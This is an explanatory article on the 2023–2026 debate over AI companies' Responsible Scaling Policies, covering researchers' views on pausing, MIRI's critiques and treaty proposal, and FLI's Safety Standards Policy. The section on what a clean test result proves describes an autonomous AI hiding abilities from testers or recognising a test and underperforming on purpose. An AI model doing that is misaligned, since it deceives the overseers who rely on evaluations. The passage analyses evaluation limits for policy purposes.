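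Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the people criticised, doubted that they held the belief ascribed to them. He gave rough estimates of his own to show how someone could be very worried and still prefer something like an RSP:

| Scenario | Greenblatt's chance of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No assumption about policy | 35% |
| A US executive order pauses scaling in 2024 | 25% |
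| A good law in 2024 requires something like RSPs, plus arguments that systems are safe | 5% |
| Strong international coordination pauses all AI progress, including chip-making, for ten years or more | 3% |

He warned that he had not considered the numbers carefully, and that they partly reflected the fact that adopting any such policy would be good news about the state of the world. If his numbers are taken at face value, regulation along RSP lines removes 30 percentage points of risk and a complete global pause removes 32. Someone with these estimates has little reason to campaign for the pause, which would be much harder to get. But the regulation was as hypothetical as the pause, and his scenarios did not include the voluntary policies that safety researchers were praising in October 2023.

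Greenblatt also distinguished between stopping large training runs and stopping everything that makes AI better. If only the training runs stop, chips pile up and methods improve, so progress may jump when the pause ends. Researchers call this an overhang. He therefore thought that a sufficient pause would mean asking chip manufacturers to mostly shut down. One critic replied that AI companies' scaling is what attracts investment in more chips, and that AI Impacts, a research group, had looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. Even if the critic is right, concern about an overhang could still have been some researchers' real reason for not supporting a pause on training.

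Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic and a prominent supporter of RSPs, came closest to giving the founders the statement they wanted. He wrote that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years if he had one. He still refused to call for a pause, because he did not think a generic pause imposed by governments would be good policy. He drew a comparison with climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that the risk was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause. Eli Tyre, another reader, pointed out that Hubinger had opened an earlier post defending RSPs by calling pause advocacy "great".

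According to Seth Herd, most serious safety researchers he heard from think the world should shut down AGI development but can't, and that a failed attempt could make extinction more likely, so they don't know what to advocate. Herd called this position consistent and honest. It also partly confirms the essay, because the researchers he describes do believe AGI development should be shut down, which is the view the founders said people were hiding.

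### What Christiano said

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published the same day as the accusation, Christiano (2023) wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately" until developers were better prepared. He thought a durable global pause that also covered chips would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. But he thought such a pause would be costly and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, so he did not want it to be the only option under consideration.

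He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. Without limits on chips, he expected such a pause to lead to faster catch-up later and to push development into countries with laxer rules. But he thought a government that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often cause temporary pauses, such as requiring better protections before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones. He did not consider voluntary commitments a substitute for regulation, and would have had serious reservations about RSPs if he had thought they made regulation harder.

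Christiano did not write the post in reply to the essay. Within about a day of the essay's publication, he commented under it that he had written the post the week before because several people had asked him to. Control AI's truck and anonymous website were attracting attention that week, so the campaign may have been one reason people asked. Christiano also said that he did not think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said building AI later and more slowly would be safer, usually with the caveat that this would be costly and politically difficult.

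The public record shows that he had been open about the size of the risk, since Control AI had been able to put his estimates of doom on the side of a truck. It is harder to check whether he had been as open about wanting a slower pace, because he described what he usually said without giving examples. His post also didn't quite match what the founders had challenged people to write. He thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to danger. His phrase "ideal world" is also gentler than their "saner world". Another reader observed that "ideal" implies nobody is to blame for falling short, whereas "saner" condemns what people are doing now.

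In a later exchange about Anthropic's policy, Christiano said that he would vote for a lower threshold, or for stricter protections on any system bigger than LLaMA, a Meta model much smaller than GPT-4. He added that he wasn't the median voter, so he would state his view and then try to persuade people or find a workable compromise. Leahy and Alfour had condemned almost exactly this reasoning, but Christiano stated his preference as well as the compromise. He had therefore answered their complaint if it was about hidden beliefs, though not if it was about asking for less than one wants, and "lying" was the wrong word for that.

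Christiano's post could still mislead a hurried reader. He wrote that RSPs could get most of the benefit of a pause and that very good ones might cut risk tenfold. A commenter who thought that even a strong international treaty would only reduce the risk from about 60 to 50 per cent pressed him on the figure. Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". His tenfold estimate therefore assumed regulation that did not exist. He made a weaker claim about Anthropic's actual policy, which was that it meaningfully reduced risk by making protections more urgent and a pause more likely if they were not ready.

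### What Karnofsky said

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, went further three days later, on 27 October. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He wanted a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI more capable, building the chips most useful for training it, and improving methods in ways that would significantly help. The pause would lift when developers could advance a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and start again before they went beyond that point. He thought the pauses might need to last for decades.

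This was a stronger demand than the FLI letter's six months, and it came from someone who had spent much of the previous few months trying to get RSPs adopted. METR thanks him for help with the framing and language of the document that defined them. In that document, ARC Evals had pitched RSPs to people on both sides of the moratorium debate, and by late October at the latest, he firmly preferred a pause.

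Karnofsky doubted that campaigning would bring about the pause he wanted. He feared a partial pause, in which some countries stopped while others carried on, or governments banned large training runs but not better methods and more chips. He thought it would probably be good for the US Congress, with broad public support, to cap training runs at about the size of the largest existing models, even if other countries did not take part. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced and the next president would probably reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement. RSPs appealed to him because people who did not share his fears could accept them, and because he hoped for wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause. When critics objected to the word "compromise", he explained that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution.

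He did not mention the essay. He said he was writing because people had told him it would help if he made clear in public whether he favoured a pause. He also argued against people who oppose an improvement because others might mistake it for a sufficient one. The campaign against RSPs was doing this, so he was responding at least to that wider dispute. It is not known whether the essay prompted him to publish when he did.

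Karnofsky's post supports the founders' accusation more than anything else the accused wrote that week. If people working on RSPs had to ask him where he stood, he had not made his view widely known. He also worried that others might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported, which is a milder version of the founders' complaint. But although he had not announced his view, nothing in the record shows him denying it or telling anyone that a pause was undesirable. He said that he had not held the view a few years earlier.

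His personal ties made the omission matter more. He was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He disclosed these ties at the top of the post. They might explain why someone would hesitate to call for a halt to those companies' work, but he had now called a halt the best outcome despite them.

### What ARC Evals changed

ARC Evals edited its definition of an RSP on 26 October, two days after the essay and one day before Karnofsky's post. METR's footnote on the change omits the old wording, so it is unclear from the footnote whether the sentence calling voluntary commitments insufficient was new or a firmer version of an earlier one.

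The timing of the edit fits the essay's complaint, as does one of the worries behind it, that readers would mistake conditional pauses for a good substitute for an immediate one. But METR does not name the readers who worried, and the founders were not the only people who had criticised the text. Akash Wasil, Miotti's co-author, told Karnofsky that he would have been less critical of ARC and Anthropic if they had been as clear as Karnofsky about the need for regulation. Karnofsky told another critic that METR had since made some edits in the direction the critic wanted. The sequence suggests that the criticism worked and that the original had left some readers with the wrong impression.

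The changes seem to have gone beyond that paragraph. Both the founders and a later critic quoted ARC Evals as calling RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground", but the phrase no longer appears in the text, and a heading about "broad appeal" now introduces the argument about the two camps. The founders had found "middle ground" the most damaging language because it implied that a pause was one of two extremes.

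ARC Evals' page on RSPs discusses regulation in its main text but mentions an immediate pause only in a footnote. There, ARC Evals says that its staff have varying views on pausing and links to statements by Christiano and by Beth Barnes, who led the organisation. Under Christiano's post, a commenter who had helped to draft the testing method in Anthropic's policy wrote that they would not be scaling up current systems if they personally ran the world. They put the chance that the right tools and fine-tuning could overcome the key limits of existing models at perhaps one in a thousand, and thought that was reason enough not to scale. Because its staff disagreed, ARC Evals could reasonably leave such statements to individuals. But an official reading the page would have had to follow the footnote's links to learn that some of the people behind RSPs would have preferred a worldwide pause.

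### What advisers left out

The broader claim, that people who advise governments on AI keep their strongest beliefs to themselves, has better support than the charge against Christiano. In a reply to *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, Tyre described conversations with policy staff he had interviewed to help evaluate grants. Many of them argued for regulation by pointing to biological weapons. They thought that danger was real, but he believed they worried more about an AI takeover and didn't mention it because doing so would hurt their credibility. Some also worried that newcomers would annoy congressional staff with a clumsy version of a proposal and ruin its chances when a better-known group raised it again. Tyre suspected that this put pressure on everyone to sound moderate. He did not call the omissions lies, and he stressed that the staff knew far more about Washington than he did.

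Another reader, Oliver Habryka, gave a specific example. At a Senate hearing in March 2023, Gary Peters asked about apocalyptic predictions and the risk from AGI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, began his answer with "I don't know". Habryka thought this misrepresented Matheny's real views. Others replied that Peters had ended by asking how soon the danger might come, and that Matheny could honestly say he didn't know. Ben Pace, who checked the exchange, noted that the two other witnesses had answered the part about apocalyptic risk, and concluded that Matheny had avoided the question without actively misleading anyone. The hearing took place six months before the first RSP, and Peters did not ask about a pause, so the exchange is evidence of caution about discussing extinction but offers little evidence about whether supporters of RSPs were hiding a wish for a pause.

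A participant in the conversation *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* had once made much the same complaint as the founders. She agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but thought the words "lying" and "cowardice" were wrong. Since moving to Washington, she had become more sympathetic to people who worked with the government.

The essay's last claim, that politicians accepted scaling because safety researchers kept quiet, has the least evidence. It names no politician who reasoned this way. The British government published its paper listing responsible capability scaling on the same day as Karnofsky's post, so neither his candour nor Christiano's could have influenced the paper.

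It also isn't obvious that politicians would have acted if all the safety researchers had called for a stop. One reader defended the founders by citing the "radical flank effect", in which a movement's most extreme members make its moderate demands easier to win by making them look reasonable. If that was happening, the founders were helping RSPs by attacking them. Amodei used this contrast when he described a moratorium as the extreme position. The effect also needs some people to stay moderate, but the founders wanted the moderates to join them.

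Their plan also required company leaders who privately wanted to stop and would say so once others had. They claimed that many such leaders existed. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, came to a different view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he still thought that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. But he rejected the idea that everyone in the race wanted to slow down and felt forced to continue. He said some did not believe in the risks and others might be willing to take them.

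## What did MIRI say about the companies' policies?

MIRI openly wanted to stop AI development, and Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide shutdown in *TIME* seven months before the Bletchley summit. On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He reviewed the nine areas on the British government's list and ranked six companies' answers. Inflection's answer came too late to include. He called most of the government's requests "fine asks" and mainly criticized what the list left out. He thought none of the six answers came close to adequate.

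### Which way the default runs

Soares wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", because any technical work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk. He still thought it was good that companies had begun to write down conditions under which they would pause, which he saw as a first step towards a policy of not advancing at all.

Soares's main complaint was about what a company does when it has no particular evidence either way. An RSP lets a developer train the next model unless a test gives a warning. Soares wanted companies to hold their models' abilities and their use of computation where they were "unless we really need to" go further, and to publish the signs that would show this need. He called the existing arrangement, in which even the most conscientious companies gave only vague conditions for stopping, "a clear recipe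 for disaster".

If a company's tests fail to reveal that its model can break into well-defended networks, an RSP lets the company go on to a bigger model. Under Soares's rule the faulty test does much less harm, because the company is paused by default and needs a separate reason to resume. His rule is also stricter than the one Miotti and Wasil proposed that week, which would let a company proceed once it had shown that the risk was acceptably low. Under Soares's wording, the company would have to wait even then, unless it also needed the stronger model.

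The weakest part of Soares's idea is that he left a placeholder where the signs of need should be listed. The obvious candidate is a careless rival about to pull ahead, and both METR and Anthropic had already written exceptions for reckless competitors. In an RSP, such an exception loosens a restriction in unusual circumstances, but under Soares's rule it could justify every training run. A company whose strategy was to keep up with its rivals could claim to need each run, so reversing the default achieves little while the company judges its own need.

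A commenter under the post agreed that the burden of proof should fall on scaling, but worried that evidence of safety might come only from the larger models that the rule forbids. Soares could accept that more easily than most people, because he did not expect the current approach to AI to scale safely to superintelligence. He thought anyone who paid attention would eventually see that the field needed very different and more transparent methods. For the same reason, he disliked the government's request for research to "identify and address" emerging risks, which he took to mean that companies would spot bad behaviour in a model, fix it and carry on. He would have preferred a request for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), because that leaves open abandoning a whole line of development.

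Soares called evaluations themselves "at least harmless" and thought they were mainly valuable because they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner.

### Three rankings of six companies

Soares asked Matthew Gray, who had read the companies' answers more closely, to add his own ranking. He also compared both rankings with a review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He calls the group that wrote it CFI, after the centre. For the review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had fifteen researchers score each company on the 42 practices in the government's paper. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for maybe meeting it and none for failing.

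| Company | Soares | Gray | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | Joint 1st | 82% (B) |
| OpenAI | 2nd, close behind | Joint 1st | 74% (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, far behind OpenAI | 3rd, far behind the leaders | 75% (C) |
| Microsoft | 4th, close behind | 4th, far behind DeepMind | 75% (C) |
| Amazon | 5th, far behind | 5th, a little behind | 58% (E) |
| Meta | 6th, far behind | 6th, far behind | 48% (F) |

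In a footnote Soares wrote that he would give every company an F, though some would get "a much higher F grade than others".

The two sets of results differ because they measure different things. The Cambridge reviewers checked whether each company's answer matched the government's list, so companies lost marks for missing documents. OpenAI had not yet published its scaling policy, Microsoft referred to OpenAI's, and DeepMind was still preparing one. Anthropic did well for having published its policy but lost marks elsewhere, mostly because it took a question about training data to be about its users' data. The percentages also overstate how many practices the companies clearly met. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company was meeting more than 82 per cent of the practices, but a company that "maybe" met all 42 would have scored 50 per cent without clearly meeting any.

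Soares and Gray considered whether a company's plan took the worst dangers seriously, drawing on what they already knew about the company. This improved their view of OpenAI, which had written that current methods of aligning AI would fail with superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Gray thought OpenAI's plan to solve this in four years "wildly unrealistic", but he liked that it was a prediction that could turn out false. Soares put Anthropic slightly ahead because it seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously.

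Soares had at first ranked Microsoft above DeepMind, whose answer seemed to him to dwell on short-term worries about bias. Gray pointed out that DeepMind mentioned biased behaviour and help with making a bioweapon in the same sentence, while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. He thought DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas. But he faulted DeepMind for changing the subject from risks to benefits. When asked about monitoring for misuse, the company described using the logs of AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, to measure the benefits to researchers, and did not mention checking whether anyone was designing harmful proteins.

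Soares moved DeepMind up in his ranking but did not fully revise the surrounding text. In the post, he still credits Microsoft with coming close to paying lip service to the right ideals and still puts DeepMind among the "low-content corporate platitudes".

Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents. Unless a company rejected the questions or gave a plainly foolish answer, he saw little to compare. One company offered at most $15,000 to people who reported security flaws and another offered $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered. He thought track records were a better guide, which drew him to Soares's proposal for outside risk assessors.

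### Actuaries, and a plan for the brink

Soares thought governments had more important things to do than collect safety policies. In his view, they should set thresholds for computation and, more generally, for models' abilities, and arrange independent risk assessments. They should also centralise and monitor AI chips, indefinitely halt the development of better ones, and have a well-developed plan for "when we get to the brink".

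Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the danger from each major laboratory, separately from the value of what it offered. The estimates would help decide whether a laboratory could continue. In theory, they would also set an insurance premium, which the company would pay immediately to everyone in the world it was putting at risk. Soares added that a proper scheme would hold some of the money for future generations, because otherwise people alive today could sell off the future cheaply.

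If the panel put the chance that a training run would kill all eight billion people at one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives. Even at a million dollars per life, much less than American regulators use, the premium would be 800 billion dollars. At the 10 per cent that some AI executives have mentioned for catastrophe, it would be a thousand times higher. No company could afford to train the model if its premium reflected the risk, so the scheme amounts to a ban for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously.

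But actuaries price house fires from records of past fires, and no such records exist for human extinction. The panel would have to rely on judgement, and experts' estimates of this risk run from almost nothing to near certainty, so whoever appointed the panel would largely determine its answer. Soares himself left alignment research off his list because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. A panel that could not tell either could hardly estimate the risk. Soares could reply that it is easier to see that nobody understands a system than to verify that somebody does, and that the panel should treat ignorance as danger. That is reasonable, but it would make the panel's answer predictable for years.

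The Future of Life Institute later set up something that resembles the panel. For its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), independent experts graded the leading companies. They judged every company's strategy for keeping human-level AI under control inadequate, and called for outsiders to check the companies' risk assessments. A newer edition, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), had seven reviewers and 37 indicators. Companies again did poorly on existential safety, the weakest category across the industry. But the reviewers worked mostly from published material and a survey that four of the nine companies did not return, whereas Soares had wanted to get beyond what companies write about themselves. The reviewers also gave grades instead of probabilities, and no company needs a passing grade to train its next model.

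Soares asked for a plan in case the evaluations started to trigger, the leading companies said they could not safely go on, and small research groups were not far behind. The scaling policies answered this poorly. Under METR's outline, the leading companies would lobby governments and, as a last resort, resume scaling. Soares did not expect the companies' problems to be easy to fix, so he wanted governments to prepare for dangers that nobody could remedy until long after the technology had become cheap and widespread.

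He did not write the plan, though his chip measures form part of it. A government that knew where the chips were could stop small groups as well as the leaders, and halting chip improvements would delay the point at which a small group could afford a dangerous training run. Better training methods would still make his limit on computation less effective over time, as they would Control AI's cap, and his ability thresholds would depend on the same immature tests as the RSPs.

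These proposals answer his complaint about RSPs better than changing the companies' own defaults would, because they take the decision away from the company. But they depend on governments sharing his view of the risk. The British government, which had just set out its nine areas, did not go nearly so far. According to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the practices "do not represent government policy that must be enacted".

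### Why MIRI turned to governments

In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would focus mainly on persuading policymakers and the public. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive since October 2023, explained the change in a mission and strategy update. MIRI had begun a new programme of alignment research in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares had written that it had "largely failed". Bourgon had little hope that anyone else would find a technical solution in time. But the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

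MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength. Over the next one to three years, this colleague expected influencing decision-makers at the companies to achieve more than regulation would. The colleague also wanted MIRI to work on how regulators could base safety standards on reliable measurements.

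In a communications strategy published on 29 May 2024, MIRI stated its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications manager feared that lawmakers would reduce any weaker proposal to an ineffective compromise, and rejected advice to be more diplomatic. The manager also claimed, without giving names or examples, that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". Leahy and Alfour had made the same accusation and called the behaviour lying. MIRI accepted that its bluntness might bring it fewer invitations in the short term. It decided not to invest in protests, which it thought other groups did better, though some of its staff took part in them as individuals.

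MIRI did make one smaller request. It asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the international rules, controls on computation and rehearsed procedures needed to halt dangerous development at short notice. This develops Soares's plan for the brink. Like an RSP, the off-switch prepares for a stop that may come later, but it could stop every developer, including rivals close behind, while an RSP binds only the company that wrote it.

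### What a clean test result proves

MIRI also set up a Technical Governance Team. Two of its members, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), explained in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* why the absence of a warning is a poor reason to continue. If a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they know only that they did not get it to succeed. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws in software. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them after several attempts.

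The safety buffer is supposed to allow for such surprises, because companies test for an early, weaker ability. Barnett and Thiergart found this idea stated in Anthropic's first policy and in Google DeepMind's framework, and implied in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2024 revision. They described two ways the buffer can fail.

The gap between the early ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than the company thinks. Suppose the gap in effective compute was threefold, instead of the sixfold that Anthropic's first policy assumed. A model that just missed the trigger at one test would have about a third of the effective compute needed for the dangerous ability. After the fourfold increase that Anthropic allowed between tests, it would have a third more than it needed, unless one of the three-monthly tests caught it first. The two abilities may also appear together, for example because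 a new method improves both at once, and then more frequent tests would give no warning.

The problem is less serious for misuse. Attackers can't do harm with an ability they can't draw out of a model, so testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing abilities out. They can be if they have access that attackers lack, such as the freedom to retrain the model for the task. But a thief who steals the weights can retrain the model too, so the tests depend on good security. This is an argument for the security promises in RSPs.

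A system acting on its own could use abilities that its testers never found, or recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Developers can train a model on worked examples to reveal hidden abilities, but they have no examples of attacks that no human has invented. An autonomous system might also cause harm during training or internal use, before it is tested for release.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot guarantee safety, but a policy can be based on probabilities. If skilled testers with good tools repeatedly fail to get a model to do something, it is less likely that the model can do it, and for weak models this can be good evidence. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

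Soares had called evaluations harmless in 2023, but Barnett and Thiergart warned that they could create a false sense of security and should not be the main basis for policy. They recommended outside auditors with the same access as the developers, and cautious red lines at which a company would halt until it could make a principled case for safety. They also expected that once a test triggered, people would have strong economic and political reasons to find a quick, incomplete fix or to call the science too immature to justify stopping. Anthropic could rewrite its own tests, which left room for this. Barnett and Thiergart admitted that "we do not have an adequate answer" to what should be done instead of relying on tests.

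*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025), a later essay in MIRI's series of personal views, examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. Collman and colleagues wanted each company to estimate the chance that it would fail to think of a dangerous ability, fail to detect one, or have no protection against one. They credited Anthropic with some good practice, such as looking for early signs of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic's policy required a compelling case that no untested threat carried substantial risk, and the company had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. They argued that an estimate of the risk could justify leaving persuasion out,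 but a lack of understanding could not.

They also noticed that Anthropic had dropped a promise by the March 2025 version of its policy. In 2023 it had committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and no other company had promised anything similar. Anthropic still promised to pause if its protections were not ready, but a company that has made no financial plans for a pause will find it harder to keep that promise.

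Soares had wanted outsiders to produce the risk estimates, whereas Collman and colleagues asked the companies to publish their own. The group expected these estimates to look poorly justified and wanted critics to be able to attack them. But it thought an honest estimate would frighten investors and politicians, which gives the companies a strong reason to refuse.

### From company policies to a treaty

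By 2025 MIRI described its focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI models through talks with policymakers. That year Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Technical Governance Team also supported milder measures. In November 2025 MIRI welcomed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as "an exciting step".

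Later that month the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which set out in detail what MIRI wanted. It proposed that states limit the scale of AI training and ban certain kinds of research, with inspections to check compliance. Development would resume only when it could go ahead without the risk of extinction, war or large-scale misuse. This applies Soares's reversed default to countries and removes the problem of a company judging its own needs. It leaves open the harder question of who would decide that development could safely resume, and how they would know.

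MIRI's leaders remained critical of Anthropic's policy, which Soares had ranked first. After Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, a change that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as substantial, Yudkowsky remarked that he would feel betrayed if he had ever put the slightest trust in it. Readers of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over whether anyone could verify that he had never trusted it. Soares's post is at least consistent with the remark, since he gave the policy an F when it was six weeks old. But he had also called such policies a useful first step, more credit than Yudkowsky was now giving.

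No government has sponsored the agreement. In the July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judged that it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it at once, but that new methods could weaken it and the political will did not yet exist. By the autumn, MIRI saw the debate opening up, citing a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, a series of incidents involving rogue AI, and calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible industry slowdown.

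## How did the Future of Life Institute rewrite Anthropic's policy?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) agreed with MIRI that companies should not decide for themselves whether to keep scaling, but its own proposal borrowed from Anthropic's policy. On 30 October 2023, the day before Soares's post, FLI published *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy*, which it updated on 6 November. The document compares seventeen proposals for governing AI and sets out FLI's own, the Safety Standards Policy, which takes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and attaches legal duties to them.

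Seven weeks earlier, in its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 10 September, FLI had asked the British government to require licences for large training runs and independent audits before release, and to adapt liability law to AI. It also suggested that companies attending the summit submit their safety plans in advance, which the government later asked them to do. The document's list of auditing experts included Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who were developing scaling policies at the time. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, likened the label "responsible scaling" to "clean coal", but FLI was clearly on better terms with the people behind the policies than Control AI was.

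### The two schemes, level by level

| Level | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | FLI's Safety Standards Policy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1: no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | No requirements | No requirements |
| ASL-2: early signs of dangerous abilities | Test for ASL-3 abilities during training, protect the weights from opportunistic thieves, publish a model card, train the model to refuse harmful requests | Register with the national authority before training; pass government safety audits wherever people can use the model |
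| ASL-3: much higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or limited autonomy | Secure the weights before training; before release, specialists must try and fail to get catastrophic help from the model | Also covers any run of 10^26 FLOP. Get a safety plan approved by the national authority before training; before release, convince authorities that the risk of major harm is below a permitted number |
| ASL-4 | Undefined. Anthropic guessed at models that are the main security threat in some field, can survive on their own in the real world, or greatly speed up AI research | Covers systems that could lead to AGI, and any run of 10^27 FLOP. An international agency must approve the safety plan, then certify a formal proof of safety |

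Under Anthropic's policy, the company runs the tests and decides what to do about the results, while FLI's version requires the developer to get permission. FLI compared this requirement to the US Food and Drug Administration's, which makes drug companies demonstrate safety to government experts.

FLI needed the computation triggers because it wanted approval before training, when nobody knows what a model will be able to do but a regulator can check the planned computation. FLI did not explain why it chose 10^26 and 10^27, but it let the international agency lower them as training methods improved. FLI's policy also had no procedure for a model below 10^26 FLOP that turned out to have ASL-3 abilities halfway through training, whereas Anthropic had written one in some detail.

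The requirements for ASL-3 and ASL-4 would have been very hard to meet. An ASL-3 developer would have had to quantify the risk of major harm, including harm from deliberate attacks, and get the estimate accepted by the authorities of every country where people could use the model. As with Control AI's danger threshold, nobody knew how to produce a number that regulators could trust. For ASL-4, FLI wanted formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The specification had to include alignment with human values, which nobody has managed to write down in a form that a proof could use. Until the agency existed, the UN Security Council would have had to approve ASL-4 systems, so the United States, China or Russia could have vetoed any of them.

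Anthropic also wrote that higher levels might require affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which it said was generally not possible to produce at the time. It planned to keep scaling towards those levels while it looked for that evidence. FLI would have required developers to stop at the threshold until they had it.

FLI also made developers of any model above ASL-1 liable for harm that the model, or anything built from it, contributed to. They would be liable even if thieves stole the weights or the developer published them. This would give companies a strong reason to invest in security. But FLI did not limit liability to careless developers, so a company with good security could still be liable for harm done with a stolen model. Firms that publish their weights would face the most risk, because they cannot control or recall the copies.

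### What the computation triggers would have done

Under FLI's policy, a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about ten times the estimate for GPT-4, would count as ASL-3 from the start, even if earlier models had passed every test. The developer would have to submit a safety plan and wait for approval before training, then submit its risk estimate and wait again before release. If the system also looked likely to lead to AGI, the ASL-4 rules would apply, even though the run uses only a fifth of the computation that triggers them automatically.

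Anthropic's policy sets no fixed compute threshold for testing, because its tests depend on growth since the last one. If the company last tested a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and its methods had not changed, it would test the new model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The next fourfold step, at 3.2 × 10^26, would fall beyond the end of the run. If better methods had doubled what each unit of computation achieves, it would test at 4 × 10^25 and again at 1.6 × 10^26. The tests required every three months might add others. If no test triggered stricter precautions, the company could finish the model and release it with ASL-2 precautions, without asking anyone outside. Control AI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent any company from training the model.

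The two campaign groups set very different compute thresholds. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was twenty times over Control AI's cap but only a fifth of the way to FLI's ASL-3 trigger. FLI would probably have treated it as ASL-2, which would have required OpenAI to register it and submit to audits. However, FLI also placed in ASL-3 any "very capable foundation model" under the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating. The final Act uses a different term and presumes that general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP carry systemic risk. If FLI's rule had followed that threshold, GPT-4 would have been ASL-3.

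Several models have since passed 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at several times that threshold, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 above it too. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so there is no complete list. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them, thought GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. A fixed computation trigger could therefore put stricter rules on the weaker of two models. FLI meant its separate triggers for dangerous abilities to catch such cases, but those triggers depend on testing models for these abilities, which the computation triggers had helped to avoid.

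No law required xAI or OpenAI to seek approval before those runs. By December 2026, proposals somewhat like FLI's were before the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release. FLI's ASL-3 rule went further by requiring permission before training.

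### Seventeen proposals and twelve criteria

For its scorecard, FLI gave each proposal a tick or a cross on twelve criteria. The first is whether the proposal includes specific safety measures, even voluntary ones. Six more cover legal duties and limits: registration, independent audits, a burden of proof on the developer, numerical limits on risk, liability, and limits on computation. Three are whether it avoids exempting open-source models, large language models and military AI. The last two are whether it calls for an international regulator and whether it refrains from calling for AI to replace humanity.

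The table gives the totals for ten of the seventeen proposals, with a separate count for the six criteria about legal duties and limits.

| Proposal | Ticks out of 12 | Legal duties and limits, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's *TIME* article | 12 | 6 |
| FLI's Safety Standards Policy | 11 | 5 |
| PauseAI's proposal | 11 | 5 |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Collaboration | 11 | 5 |
| EU AI Act, compromise proposal | 8 | 3 |
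| EU AI Act, French revision | 6 | 3 |
| President Biden's executive order | 6 | 1 |
| Anthropic's policy | 5 | 0 |
| UK government's *Emerging processes* | 5 | 0 |
| Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | 1 | 0 |

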